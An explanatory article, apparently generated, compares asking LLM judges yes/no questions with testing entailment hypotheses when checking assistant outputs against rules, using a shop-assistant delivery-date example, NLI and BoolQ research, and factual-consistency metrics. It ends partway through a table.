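# Checking AI outputs against requirements: asking a yes/no question or testing an entailment hypothesis

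## The two ways of posing a requirement to a judge

Checking an AI system's output against a requirement means deciding whether a response satisfies a rule written in ordinary language, such as a user's instruction, a clause in a company's policy or an item in a marking rubric. The response includes the output and as much of the preceding conversation as a reader needs to understand it. People can do the checking, but a heavily used assistant produces far more text than they can read, so developers give much of the work to a judge, which is any model that returns a verdict on whether a response meets a requirement. They can ask the judge a yes/no question about the response, or have it test whether a statement about the response follows from the response.

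For example, an online shop's chat assistant might have the rule "Do not give a delivery date unless the order number has been confirmed." A customer writes that her parcel is late and asks when it will come, but doesn't give an order number. The assistant breaks the rule by replying, "Sorry about the wait! Your parcel will arrive on Friday."

Under the question framing, the judge receives the conversation and the question "Does the assistant give a delivery date without confirming the order number?" The right answer is yes. Under the entailment framing, the judge receives the conversation as a premise and decides whether it entails the hypothesis "The assistant gives a delivery date without confirming the order number." The right verdict is that it does. Both versions check for a breach of the requirement, but a developer could also write both to check for compliance.

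In published comparisons, question answering has been more than twenty percentage points more accurate than entailment, even though the question and the hypothesis differ by little more than a "does" and a question mark. There is good reason to doubt that the wording alone caused this gap, because the two framings come from separate lines of research that used different models, training data and permitted answers.

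### Entailment

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how a hypothesis stands to a premise, with three labels to choose from. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph and asked them to write three more. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", their instructions offered these models:

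- "There are animals outdoors" is definitely true, so the label is entailment.
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, so the label is neutral.
- "The pets are sitting on a couch" is definitely false, so the label is contradiction.

The resulting corpus has 570,152 pairs. A model trained on pairs like these is an NLI classifier. In the shop example, the full conversation entails the hypothesis. If the assistant had asked for the order number and checked it first, the conversation would contradict the hypothesis. If the judge saw only the final reply, the label would be neutral, because that message doesn't show what happened earlier.

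The entailment task grew out of a series of public competitions, the first of which Dagan, Glickman and Magnini describe in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). It had two labels, true and false, and a deliberately informal definition: a text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from the text. Annotators marked a pair as true even when the inference was very probable rather than certain. For example, one text mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. The pair counts as true, although he could in theory have survived into 1994. Entailment in these datasets is therefore what a reasonable reader would conclude, which is roughly what a "yes" is too. It doesn't require proof, so it isn't the stricter test that it is often assumed to be in requirement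 checking.

Many of the hypotheses also began as questions. For example, annotators took "Who is Ariel Sharon?", found a text that mentioned Israel's Prime Minister, Ariel Sharon, and turned the question into the statement "Ariel Sharon is Israel's Prime Minister". *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues, 2008) reports that the organisers first tried the third label in a 2007 pilot and added it to the main task a year later.

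### Yes/no questions

Yes/no reading comprehension gives a model a passage and a question and requires it to answer "yes" or "no". The best-known dataset is *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which pairs each of 16,000 questions, most of them from anonymised Google searches, with a paragraph from Wikipedia. Annotators could mark a question as unanswerable from the article, but the dataset keeps only the questions answered yes or no. A model trained on BoolQ therefore gets no examples in which the passage leaves the question open.

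The questions required a good deal of inference. In the paper's classification, fewer than 40% required only recognizing a paraphrase. Another 6.6% depended on something the passage leaves out. One question is whether the daughter of the speed skater Bonnie Blair made the Olympic team. The passage describes the daughter's skating and would surely have mentioned it, so the answer is no. The shop's rule calls for the same kind of reasoning. The judge has to notice that the assistant never confirmed the order number, because no sentence in the conversation states this.

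Clark and colleagues also found that the two tasks overlap heavily. They trained a small neural network on MultiNLI, an NLI corpus of about 392,000 pairs, then trained it further on BoolQ, using the probability of "entailment" as the probability of "yes". Training on MultiNLI first raised accuracy on their development questions from 69.6% to 75.6%. The best question-answering dataset they tried in its place raised it only to 72.8%.

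"BoolQ: Exploring the Surprising Difficulty of Natural Yes/No Questions" also reports that rewriting the BoolQ questions as statements did not improve the transfer from MultiNLI. This is only weak evidence that sentence form hardly matters, because the paper describes the work as preliminary and gives no figures for it. The published results also all come from models that were trained further on BoolQ, and so had thousands of examples from which to learn how questions work. Without that further training, none of the models did better than always guessing "yes". An NLI classifier that has not been trained on questions may well handle them badly, and the experiment does not show whether it would.

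### LLM judges and typed decision models

An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model that a developer prompts for a verdict on whether a response meets a requirement. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) cites G-Eval and Prometheus as early examples of judges that score outputs against explicit criteria. The developer can ask the judge the yes/no question, or give it the premise and hypothesis and ask for one of the three NLI labels. The developer can also write the requirement as a criterion statement, a declarative sentence that the judge marks as met or not met. For the shop, this might read "The assistant gives no delivery date before confirming the order number". A criterion statement is worded like a hypothesis but has two possible answers, like a yes/no question.

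Typed decision models are much newer. The company TypeSafe released Jev, the first product described as one, on 15 September 2026, and Tang and Zheng found 28 papers on such models from 19 to 24 September alone. A typed decision model takes a text, a question and the caller's list of answer options, and returns only a probability for each option. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) formally defines the output as a list of non-negative numbers, one for each option, that sum to 1. For a yes/no question, the model returns only the probability of "yes".

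*GLiDE* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a parcel has arrived damaged, two photos are attached, and the question is what the agent should do next. The desired output is 0.64 for a refund, 0.21 for a replacement, 0.11 for escalation and 0.04 for asking the customer for more information. To get such scores from a language model, *GLiDE* gives each option a one-letter code and ends the prompt where the model would write the code of its answer. The model's next-token probabilities then supply the scores, so the model doesn't need to generate any text.

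Other designs produce the same kind of output in different ways. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes one that inserts a marker into the input for each option and computes a score at each marker. In *Decision Models* (2026), StartLux AutoThink sometimes generates reasoning before it answers, but the typed answer has the same form either way. "Typed" describes the form of the answer, so a developer can put a hypothesis in the question slot and offer "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" as the options. Tang and Zheng count NLI classifiers among the predecessors of these models because developers were already using them to sort texts under labels chosen at the time of use.

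Early evidence suggests that any gain in accuracy comes more from the underlying model and its training than from the new typed interface. Tang and Zheng found five papers that examined ordinary label probabilities, the closest thing to a fair comparison. In one, a purpose-built typed output layer and the standard output layer of the same language model both scored 0.761. Their review covers only the first nine days after Jev's release.

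### Four things that change together

The gap of more than twenty points comes from *Cross-Policy Compliance Detection via Question Answering* (Saeidi et al., 2021), which tested whether systems could determine if a described case complied with a written policy, including policies absent from the training data. Its question-answering method reached an accuracy of 0.69, against 0.44 for an existing entailment method. When the training data came from another domain, the accuracies were 0.59 and 0.37. These figures alone don't establish that requirements should be given to judges as questions, because the methods in a comparison of this kind can differ in at least four respects, any one of which could put the questions ahead.

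| What differs | Question side | Entailment side | How questions could win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence form | "Does the assistant give a date…?" | "The assistant gives a date…" | The model handles questions better than statements |
| Model | A large language model | A small NLI classifier | The larger model copes better with a long conversation |
| Answer options | Yes or no | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | Two options leave fewer ways to be wrong |
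| Decomposition | Several short questions and a rule for combining the answers | One hypothesis for the whole requirement | Each step is easier |

Only the first row concerns the choice between a question and a statement. The other three cover separate decisions that a developer can make under either framing.

The older datasets show that sentence form and answer options are separate choices. The FraCaS project of the mid-1990s wrote its inference problems as questions, and most of its answers were "yes", "no" or "don't know". *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, which MacCartney prepared later, adds a declarative version of each question. From the premise "No delegate finished the report", the original question is "Did any delegate finish the report on time?" and the new hypothesis is "Some delegate finished the report on time". The answer is no in both forms. FraCaS has questions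 with three answers and BoolQ has questions with two, while the 2005 competition had statements with two labels and Bowman and colleagues' corpus has statements with three.

The number of labels can change a score considerably even when the system stays the same. In the 2008 competition, the organisers scored each three-label submission a second time with "contradiction" and "unknown" (their name for neutral) merged into one label. Merging can only raise accuracy, because right answers stay right and some wrong ones become right. The best entry rose from 0.685 to 0.72. A much weaker one rose from 0.309 to 0.531, because it had confused the two merged labels on 22% of the pairs. *Overview of the Fourth Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (2008) reports an average of 0.51 with three labels and 0.564 with two. Merging can also change the ranking of the systems. Of two entries named "boeing",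 the one that led by 0.481 to 0.459 with three labels trailed by 0.547 to 0.565 with two. Anyone comparing a yes/no judge with a three-label classifier has to merge the labels first, and merging also raises the baseline that a useful system must beat. On Bowman and colleagues' corpus, a system that always gives the most common answer scores about a third with three labels and 66% with two.

The model also matters because of the length of the texts it was trained on. Premises in Bowman and colleagues' corpus average 14 tokens (words or pieces of words), while BoolQ passages average 108, and a conversation with a shop assistant can be longer still. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) reviews attempts to use NLI classifiers to check summaries against their source documents. Off-the-shelf classifiers did poorly, partly because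 they relied on word overlap between the two texts, and one group obtained a significant improvement by training on longer premises. Those classifiers were still testing hypotheses, so the improvement did not come from asking questions.

Decomposition means splitting one requirement into several smaller checks and combining their answers by a rule. The shop's rule splits into two questions: "Does the reply give a delivery date?" and "Did the assistant confirm the order number first?" The assistant has broken the rule if the first answer is yes and the second is no. A developer could write the same two checks as hypotheses, so any benefit from splitting is available with either framing. In practice, splitting has tended to be more common with questions. The question-answering metrics that Huang and colleagues describe generate a set of questions about a summary, though the expected answers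 are names and key phrases rather than yes or no. Typed decision models may make splitting into questions more common still, because they can take many questions about one text in a single call. In a study that Tang and Zheng review, asking Jev for 17 labels of a contract at once instead of one raised the median response time only from 1.15 to 1.22 seconds, although, according to the study, network delays may explain the small difference.

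Saeidi and colleagues' method also decomposes a policy, turning it into a set of questions and a logical expression that combines the answers. A question-answering model then answers each question about the case. The entailment method it was compared with did not decompose the policy. *Policy Compliance Detection via Expression Tree Inference* (2022) reports that the entailment method used the policy as the premise and the case as the hypothesis, unlike the shop example. If the shop example followed that pattern, the shop's rule would be the premise, and the model would have to decide whether a rule about order numbers entails a conversation about a late parcel.

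## Rewriting a requirement as a question or a hypothesis

Requirements are usually written as commands, such as "Do not give a delivery date unless the order number has been confirmed." A judge can't answer a command with yes or no, and a conversation can't entail one, so someone has to rewrite the requirement as a question or a hypothesis first. A bad rewrite leads to wrong verdicts however good the judge is.

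### Commands and the statements that match them

Logicians met this obstacle in the 1930s. In *Imperatives and logic*, Jørgensen (1937) pointed out that people can obey or ignore a command, and can think it justified or not, but the command itself can't be true or false. By the usual definition, the premises and conclusion of an inference must be true or false, so commands shouldn't be able to serve as either. Yet "Keep your promises" and "This is a promise of yours" seem to imply "Keep this promise". Philosophers call this conflict Jørgensen's dilemma.

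Jørgensen endorsed a solution proposed by Walter Dubislav, which Hansen explains in detail in *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?*. Each command has a matching sentence that describes how things are when people obey it. For "Thou shalt not kill", the sentence is "No human being kills any other human being". Hansen finds that even philosophers who refuse to reduce commands to statements accept that every command has such a sentence, true if people satisfy the command and false if they violate it, because otherwise nobody could tell whether anyone had obeyed.

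A response can entail this satisfaction statement. For the shop, the statement is "The assistant did not give a delivery date without first confirming the order number."

Hofstadter and McKinsey (1939), in *On the Logic of Imperatives*, went further and gave formal rules for commands. Philosophers usually read their system as a "logic of satisfaction", in which one command entails another if nobody could satisfy the first without also satisfying the second. Hansen doubts that people want this from a logic of commands. On the same reading, "Confirm the order number" would entail "The assistant confirmed the order number", which is absurd as a conclusion from an order alone. It holds only in the sense that an assistant that satisfied the order must have confirmed the number. Hansen goes on to argue that there is no logic of imperatives at all. Requirements can still be checked without one,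 because the developer wants to know whether the assistant satisfied an existing command, and a judge can determine that without deriving new commands.

The logic of satisfaction also shows why it is risky to check a narrower statement than the rule requires. In Dubislav's example, the command "Thou shalt not kill" implies "Cain shall not kill Abel". If Cain kills Abel, he has broken the general command, but if he does not, another killing may still have broken it. Similarly, a developer could test whether the assistant named a weekday without confirming the order number. A positive result would prove a breach, but a negative one would not prove compliance, because the assistant might have written "on the 14th" instead.

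### Why "did" works and "must" does not

"The assistant must confirm the order number before giving a delivery date" is a poor hypothesis, even though it is a declarative sentence, because it states the rule rather than describing the reply. If the premise contains only the customer's message and the assistant's reply, the correct label is neutral, because neither establishes whether the shop has such a rule. If the premise also includes the developer's instructions to the assistant, with the rule among them, the correct label is entailment. In both cases, the label doesn't depend on whether the assistant followed the rule, so the check is useless. The question "Must the assistant confirm the order number first?" has the same problem.

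A developer needs the distinction Vranas (2011) draws in *New Foundations for Imperative Logic II* between obeying a command and the command being binding. You obey the command "Surrender!" if you surrender, and the command is binding if you have a reason to surrender. A "did" sentence tests for obedience, while a "must" sentence is closer to a claim that the rule is binding. A "must" sentence may not even be a claim. In *Imperatives*, Condoravdi and Lauer give the example of a lecturer who tells a class that the assignment "must be in my mailbox by noon". The lecturer creates an obligation by saying this, so the sentence functions as a command though it is phrased as a statement.

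*CoPrompter* (Joshi, Shahid and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that does this conversion automatically for people who write prompts. It takes an instruction such as "The conclusion should include a bullet list of three specific takeaways" and turns it into "Does the conclusion include a bullet list of three specific takeaways?" The tool also stores the expected answer, here "yes", which now carries the obligation that "should" expressed in the instruction.

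### The shop's rule step by step

The conversion of the shop's rule takes six steps:

1. Name the one who has to act. Hofstadter and McKinsey called a command that does so a directive, and one that doesn't, such as "Let there be light!", a fiat. The shop's rule names nobody. If the developer converts it to "No delivery date appears in the conversation", the statement becomes false as soon as the customer writes "You promised me Wednesday". The hypothesis has to be about the assistant.
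2. Replace the command with a report: "The assistant did not give a delivery date unless it had confirmed the order number." The past tense helps because "The assistant does not give…" can also describe a general habit, which one conversation can't establish.
3. Fix the order of events. An assistant that gives the date and then asks for the order number has broken the rule, so "without first confirming" is clearer than "unless".
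4. Settle what counts. The developer has to decide whether "by the weekend" is a delivery date, and whether repeating the customer's number back is enough to confirm it.
5. Choose whether to look for compliance or for a breach. The breach statement is "The assistant gave a delivery date without first confirming the order number."
6. For the entailment framing, use the statement as the hypothesis and record which labels pass. For the question framing, rearrange it into "Did the assistant give a delivery date without first confirming the order number?" and record that "no" passes.

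The question and hypothesis framings differ only in the last step of the conversion, so they share most of the work and most of the opportunities for error. A developer who picks the question framing to avoid rewriting the rule therefore saves very little work.

### Which text should be the premise

The steps above assume that the response is the premise. The entailment method in *Cross-Policy Compliance Detection via Question Answering* used the policy as the premise instead, because one policy typically comes with several cases. Saeidi and colleagues matched entailment to "complies", contradiction to "does not comply" and neutral to "not enough information".

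The direction matters because entailment runs one way. If the response entails the satisfaction statement, a reader who accepts the transcript should also accept that the assistant kept the rule. A policy entails a description of a case only if it guarantees that the case happens, which policies rarely do. Suppose the premise is "The assistant never gives a delivery date without first confirming the order number", and the hypothesis describes a conversation in which the assistant asked for the number, checked it and then gave a date. The assistant followed the rule, but the rule does not imply that this conversation took place, so the correct label is neutral.

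Contradiction, however, doesn't depend on order, because two statements that can't both be true conflict whichever comes first. With the policy as premise, an NLI classifier can therefore detect a breach, but it can't strictly prove compliance. To label compliance, it would have to learn a new meaning for "entailment", which training on labelled policy cases can teach it. Saeidi and colleagues also tested a version trained only on Bowman and colleagues' caption pairs, which couldn't have taught it this meaning. Their question-answering method put the case in the passage slot and asked about it, so the two methods differed in direction as well as framing. The published gap between them includes any effect of direction.

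A developer can also put the policy and the response together in the premise and always use the same hypothesis, "The response complies with the policy." An entailment verdict would then mean that the response complies. The policy doesn't need to be rewritten, but the judge has to decide what counts as a delivery date and what counts as confirmation. When the verdict is wrong, the developer can't easily tell whether the judge misread the policy or the conversation.

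### Prohibitions

Suppose the assistant had replied, "Sorry about the wait! Could you tell me your order number?" This reply follows the rule by leaving out a delivery date. A person who has read the whole conversation would immediately accept the hypothesis "The assistant did not give a delivery date" because no such date appears in the transcript.

An NLI classifier may well return neutral, because its training premises describe only part of a scene. "Two dogs are running through a field" doesn't mention a cat, but it doesn't rule one out either, so "There is no cat" is neutral. A classifier that treats a transcript the same way will also return neutral when the transcript doesn't mention dates.

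When a rule forbids something, the hypothesis should describe the breach. If the hypothesis is "The assistant gave a delivery date", a developer can fail the response on entailment and pass it on neutral or contradiction. For a rule that requires something, such as an apology, the hypothesis can be "The assistant apologised". The response should then pass only on entailment, because neutral means that the judge found no apology.

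Both policies work only if the premise is complete. When the judge is given only the final reply, neutral is the right label for the full breach statement, but counting neutral as a pass would approve a reply that may well break the rule. The developer should add the missing messages or record the check as undecided.

If the assistant must not give a delivery date, the question can be "Did the assistant give a delivery date?", and the answer "no" passes. But when the only options are "yes" and "no", "no" is the answer both when the conversation shows that something didn't happen and when it doesn't show that it did. These are equivalent for anything the assistant might have written if the judge has the full transcript. If part of the transcript is missing, answering "no" to "Did the assistant confirm the order number?" may be wrong, because the missing part could contain the confirmation.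 A third option, "cannot tell", avoids this error.

The third option needs suitable training examples. BoolQ has none, so Saeidi and colleagues made some by pairing passages with random questions and labelling them "not enough information". Those pairs can teach a model to recognise when a passage is about a different subject, but they prepare it poorly for the harder case, where the passage is on the right subject but is missing one detail.

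An unconditional prohibition doesn't need a "not applicable" answer. For example, a response that doesn't mention dates complies with a ban on giving them, so it should pass.

### Rules with a condition

Vranas (2008), in *New Foundations for Imperative Logic I*, argues that conditional commands have three possible outcomes. Someone told "If you love me, kiss me" satisfies the command by loving and kissing the speaker, violates it by loving but not kissing the speaker, and avoids it by not loving the speaker, whether or not they kiss. Other logicians have called this third outcome "inapplicable", "void" or "neutral". The name "neutral" is confusing in requirement checking, because the neutral label in NLI means that the text doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true, while a conversation can clearly show that a rule's condition never arose.

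Hofstadter and McKinsey rejected Karl Menger's suggestion that commands need a three-valued logic. A developer who only wants to catch breaches doesn't need a third value either, because the answer to "Did the assistant give a delivery date without first confirming the order number?" is "no" when there was no date. The compliance question, "Did the assistant confirm the order number before giving a delivery date?", is harder to answer if the assistant never gave a date, because "yes" describes something that didn't happen and "no" looks like a breach. This question needs "not applicable" as an option, which should count as a pass when deciding whether to send the reply.

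The choice is harder for measuring how often an assistant keeps a rule, because what counts as not applicable depends on how the developer words the condition. The shop's rule can become "If you have not confirmed the order number, do not give a date" or "If you give a date, confirm the order number first", and both forbid the same thing. The table applies Vranas's three outcomes to 100 invented conversations.

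| What the assistant did | Conversations | "If not confirmed, give no date" | "If you give a date, confirm first" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no date, had not confirmed | 60 | Kept | Not applicable |
| Gave no date, had confirmed | 10 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Gave a date, had confirmed | 20 | Not applicable | Kept |
| Gave a date, had not confirmed | 10 | Broken | Broken |

If every conversation without a breach passes, the assistant scores 90% under both wordings. If the developer excludes conversations where the rule doesn't apply, the assistant scores 60 out of 70 (86%) with the first wording and 20 out of 30 (67%) with the second. The assistant's behavior is the same in both cases, so a compliance rate that excludes these conversations means little unless the developer also states the condition under which the rule applies.

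Splitting the rule into two checks gives the condition its own answer. Saeidi and colleagues combine the answers with logical operators that can handle missing information. If a breach requires both "The assistant gave a date" and "The assistant had not confirmed the number", a "no" to the first means there was no breach, even when the judge can't tell whether the second is true. Their three answers are yes, no and not enough information, so there is no separate answer for "not applicable". Their training data marks a question as lacking information if the original conversation never reached it, which sometimes happened because an earlier answer had made it irrelevant. A developer who wants to know how often the rule applied has to record the answer about the condition separately.

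### Requirements about the text itself

A requirement such as "Keep replies under 50 words" is about the reply as a piece of writing, but NLI training mostly concerns the world that a text describes. Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018), in *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, sorted 100 MultiNLI examples by hand according to the reasoning each required. Only one required reasoning about the genre, structure or author of the text. Five required reasoning about people's mental states and attitudes, the category closest to judging tone. The figures were 12 and 48 for hypotheses made from RACE, a collection of reading questions from English exams. The samples are small, but they suggest that MultiNLI contains very little that would help a classifier learn to check length, format or tone.

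Even the shop's rule has a mild form of this difficulty. The bare text "Your parcel will arrive on Friday" entails that the parcel will arrive on Friday, but the developer wants to test whether the assistant gave a delivery date, which is a hypothesis about what the assistant wrote. Labelling each message with its speaker, or beginning the premise with "The assistant wrote", lets a hypothesis describe the reply itself.

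That doesn't help with counting. The assistant's reply about Friday has ten words, so it entails "The reply has fewer than 50 words." If a judge has the full text and returns neutral for a length rule, it has made a mistake, and neutral should count as neither a pass nor a failure. It is better to count the words with a few lines of code. The same goes for a yes/no question about length, where a "no" from a language model is just an unreliable count. Format rules can be undecidable if the developer's software strips out bullet points before the judge sees the reply. Neutral is then correct, but it doesn't show what the customer saw. "Not applicable" is useful when a format rule has a condition that isn't met, such as "Put lists in bullet points" when the reply has no list, and that label should count as a pass.

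A judge is better suited than code to checking tone. The hypothesis "The assistant's reply was polite" and the question "Was the assistant's reply polite?" can both be judged from the reply. If a rule requires a polite tone, a "neutral" result for the hypothesis or a "no" to the question should in principle count as a failure, though what either result means depends on what the developer counts as polite.

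### Vague terms

When a requirement is vague, such as "Be friendly", the judge may have all the text it needs and still have no clear answer. Some shops would consider "Sorry about the wait! Your parcel will arrive on Friday" friendly, while others would find it curt. A neutral label could mean that the reply doesn't show enough of the assistant's manner, or that its friendliness is borderline. With a yes/no question, the judge has to choose, and a "no" may mean only that its standard is stricter than the shop's. "Not applicable" would be wrong, because any reply can be more or less friendly.

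There is no sound default for neutral verdicts, because passing them accepts every borderline reply and failing them rejects replies that most customers would like. Before any judging takes place, Joshi and colleagues' tool tags questions that people could interpret in different ways and lets the user add a definition or examples. They had surveyed 28 prompt engineers at an IT company and found that subjective instructions often went wrong because people read them differently. The shop could ask "Did the assistant apologise for the delay or thank the customer for waiting?", which loses some of the meaning of "friendly" but can be answered without relying on the judge's taste. A developer who wants to keep the broader word should send neutral verdicts to a person.

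### Converting questions into statements automatically

A developer with hundreds of requirements, or with a checklist already written as questions, may want software to do the rewriting. Most research on this deals with questions that begin with words like "who" and "where", which the software has to merge with their answers. Demszky and colleagues did this to turn question-answering datasets into NLI training data, and produced more than 500,000 examples. In their method, "Who called Taylor?" with the answer "Liz" becomes the hypothesis "Liz called Taylor", and the passage that came with the question becomes the premise.

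Writing rules for this by hand is laborious. *Improving Retrieval-Based Question Answering with Deep Inference Models* (2018) describes a converter that recognises 36 types of question, with an average of four rules for each. Demszky and colleagues' rule-based system identifies the question word, the main verb and any auxiliary verbs or loose prepositions, then rearranges them. To convert "Where does Jim go to buy groceries?", it has to identify that "where" belongs with "go", not "buy", and supply a preposition missing from the question.

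They also trained a neural network on statements written by paid crowd workers. The workers saw the question and answer but not the passage, so that they wouldn't add information from it. The same precaution makes sense for requirements, since someone who has read a particular response may tailor the hypothesis to it. In samples of 100, 91% of the statements workers wrote from scratch were grammatical and complete, compared with 97% of those they made by correcting the rule-based system's output.

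The neural network's output exactly matched one of the human versions in 44% to 57% of cases, depending on the dataset, and the rule-based system's output did so in 30% to 54%. These figures understate how often the statements were usable, because a question and answer can be converted well in several ways. On a five-point scale for completeness, where 4 meant the meaning was intact, human statements scored 4.8 and both systems scored only 0.2 to 0.3 lower. The gap was wider for grammar, where human statements scored 4.6, the neural network's 3.9 and the rule-based system's 3.8.

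The two systems made different kinds of mistakes:

- The rules produced "Madonna was born in August 16, 1958", with the wrong preposition. They also did badly on "how many" questions, because they failed to copy the noun that follows "how many" into the statement.
- The neural network usually chose better prepositions, but it sometimes changed the content. Asked to convert a question about when Johnson crashed into the wall, it wrote that he "shot into the wall".
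- Both systems did worst on "which" questions, where they had to decide how much of the question's opening phrase to keep and where to put it.

The change from "crashed" to "shot" is the most worrying of these for requirement checking. A judge can usually still understand a hypothesis with a wrong preposition, but if a fluent hypothesis describes a different event, the judge will give a confident verdict about that event instead of the one in the requirement.

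Demszky and colleagues filtered out questions without a question word, so none of their figures apply directly to yes/no questions. These should be easier to turn into statements, since "Did the assistant give a delivery date?" only needs "did" removed and "give" changed to "gave". About 10% of the rule-based system's mistakes came from faulty grammatical analysis, mainly where "did" or "does" leaves the main verb in its base form. In "When did the war end?", for example, the software mislabels "end" as a noun. Yes/no questions are open to the same error, because nearly all of those about an assistant's behaviour use "did" or "does".

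*Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?* (Chen, Choi and Durrett, 2021) used conversion to check answers, a task closer to checking requirements. One model proposed an answer to a question. A larger language model, trained on Demszky and colleagues' examples, merged the question and answer into a hypothesis. To produce the premise, another model rewrote the sentence containing the answer so that it made sense on its own, for instance by replacing "The series" with the name of the series. An NLI classifier then accepted the answer if the premise entailed the hypothesis and rejected it otherwise.

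In Chen and colleagues' opening example, the question is who plays the bad guy in *The Good Place*, and the proposed answer, Ted Danson, is right. The verdict is still "not entailed", because the premise shows that Danson plays a character called Michael but not that Michael is the bad guy. Chen and colleagues treat missing information as grounds for rejection. On a dataset that includes unanswerable questions, a classifier trained on MultiNLI rejected 78.5% of the answers proposed for the unanswerable questions and accepted 82.5% of the correct answers to the answerable ones.

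They examined 300 wrong verdicts, 100 from each of three datasets, made by a classifier trained on both converted questions and MultiNLI. Faulty conversion explained only seven of them, three in one dataset and two in each of the others. Sometimes the proposed answer was of the wrong type, so that "How old is the vice president of the United States?" became "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States". With long and complicated questions, the converter sometimes copied the beginning and left out the answer. Five of the seven conversion errors made the classifier accept a wrong answer. The statement about Pence, for example, was true but didn't give his age. Similarly, if a conversion of the shop's rule left out "without first confirming the order number", the check could fail every reply with a date in it, and the mistake could go unnoticed.

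Many more errors came from premises that didn't contain the evidence. In 98 of the 300 cases, the answer was right but the premise didn't support it, because the information was either missing from the source passage or elsewhere in it. Chen and colleagues argue that it is better to reject an answer when the passage doesn't support it. The cases where the evidence was elsewhere are like those where a judge sees the assistant's final reply without the earlier messages.

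A wrong answer does not always correspond to contradiction, nor an unanswerable question to neutral. Demszky and colleagues give the example of the premise "The score was negative". The question "What was the exact score?" is unanswerable from this premise, but the proposed answer "10" contradicts it. They therefore use only two labels, entailed and not entailed. They also asked crowd workers to rate 2,000 statements about film plots. Based on the ratings, more than 90% of the statements made from correct answers were more likely true than false, while about 80% of those made from wrong answers were not likely to be true. About half of the statements in each group did not fit a strict division into entailment and contradiction, so a "no" in a question-answering dataset is weak evidence for a contradiction label.

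Chen and colleagues also tested the MultiNLI classifier without converting the questions into statements. They gave it the original question with the answer added, and its performance fell on all five datasets they used. This supplies some of the evidence missing from Clark and colleagues' work on BoolQ, since an NLI classifier with no training on questions seems to need statements. The test may exaggerate the effect for requirements, because "Who called Taylor? Liz" is a stranger input than a yes/no question, which already contains a complete claim.

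The entailment check was most useful when combined with question answering. When the system answered only the 20% of questions it was most confident about, adding the NLI classifier raised its score for matching the reference answers from 81.6 to 87.1. Classifiers trained only on existing NLI data did poorly as the sole check, so the result doesn't support replacing the question-answering model.

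Chen and colleagues had to convert a new question and answer for every verdict, so at best they could keep the error rate small. A shop converts each rule once and uses the resulting statement on every conversation, so a person can easily check the statement before it goes into use. That person should also try it on one conversation that keeps the rule, one that breaks it and one where the rule's condition never arises.

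## Evidence from factual-consistency metrics

Much of the published evidence on questions and entailment comes from research on a related problem, checking whether a summary written by a language model agrees with the document it summarises. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers built two kinds of metric (programs that score summaries automatically) for this. Question-based metrics generate questions about the summary and look for the answers in the document. Entailment-based metrics test whether the document entails the summary. Newer methods have largely replaced both, but the old comparisons show how much a result can depend on things other than the choice between questions and entailment.

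In *TRUE*, Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) call a text factually consistent if all the factual information it conveys is consistent with the source. A true statement that the source doesn't support is therefore still an error.

Suppose the shop logs each complaint and has a language model summarise the log. One log reads, "Ms Reed ordered a kettle on Monday. The courier delivered it to her neighbour on Thursday. She complained on Friday." The summary reads, "The courier delivered the kettle to Ms Reed on Thursday." The only error in the summary is the recipient.

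### Asking questions about the summary

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced a question-based metric called QAGS. It has four steps:

1. Select answers. Software picks out the names and noun phrases in the summary.
2. Generate questions. A language model writes questions that those names and phrases would answer, using the summary as context.
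3. Query both texts. A question-answering model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.
4. Compare the answers. The metric measures how many words the two answers share, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averages the result over all the questions.

For the kettle summary, good questions would give these results, ignoring "a" and "the":

| Answer from the summary | Question | Answer from the log | Overlap |
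|---|---|---|---|
| the courier | Who delivered the kettle? | the courier | 1 |
| the kettle | What did the courier deliver? | a kettle | 1 |
| Ms Reed | Who did the courier deliver the kettle to? | her neighbour | 0 |
| Thursday | When did the courier deliver the kettle? | Thursday | 1 |

The summary scores 0.75, and the mistake is in the row with the zero. In practice, QAGS generates 100 candidate questions for each summary and keeps the 20 most probable. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles, its scores correlated at 0.55 with human judgments, where 1 is a perfect match. With only five questions per summary, the correlation was 0.42.

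*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) added questions generated from the source to test whether the summary covers the source's important content. These questions lowered the metric's correlation with human ratings of consistency from 0.465, when it used only questions from the summary, to 0.42. QuestEval can also return "unanswerable". Scialom and colleagues trained it to do so partly by pairing questions with unrelated paragraphs, much as Saeidi and colleagues did for policy questions.

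*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) is the most refined metric of this kind. It discards any question that the summary can't answer and scores any question that the source can't answer as zero. It replaces word overlap with a trained model that rates how well two answers match.

### Where the questions go wrong

Wang and colleagues checked 400 of the questions QAGS generated, along with the answers, and found that 8.75% of the questions were nonsensical. The question-answering model answered incorrectly in 32.5% of cases when using the article, but in only 1.75% when using the much shorter summary. In another 8%, both answers were correct but worded differently. Scialom and colleagues give the example of "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics", which mean the same thing but score zero because they share no words.

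Using a stronger question-answering model made little difference to the final scores, even though it should reduce the number of wrong answers. Wang and colleagues tried three models, and the one that answered questions best produced the scores that correlated least with human judgments on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries. Fabbri and colleagues found something similar when they changed one component of their metric at a time. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing scores 50%. The complete metric scored 77.5% on their validation data.

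| Component | Best choice | Worst alternative | Score with the worst alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
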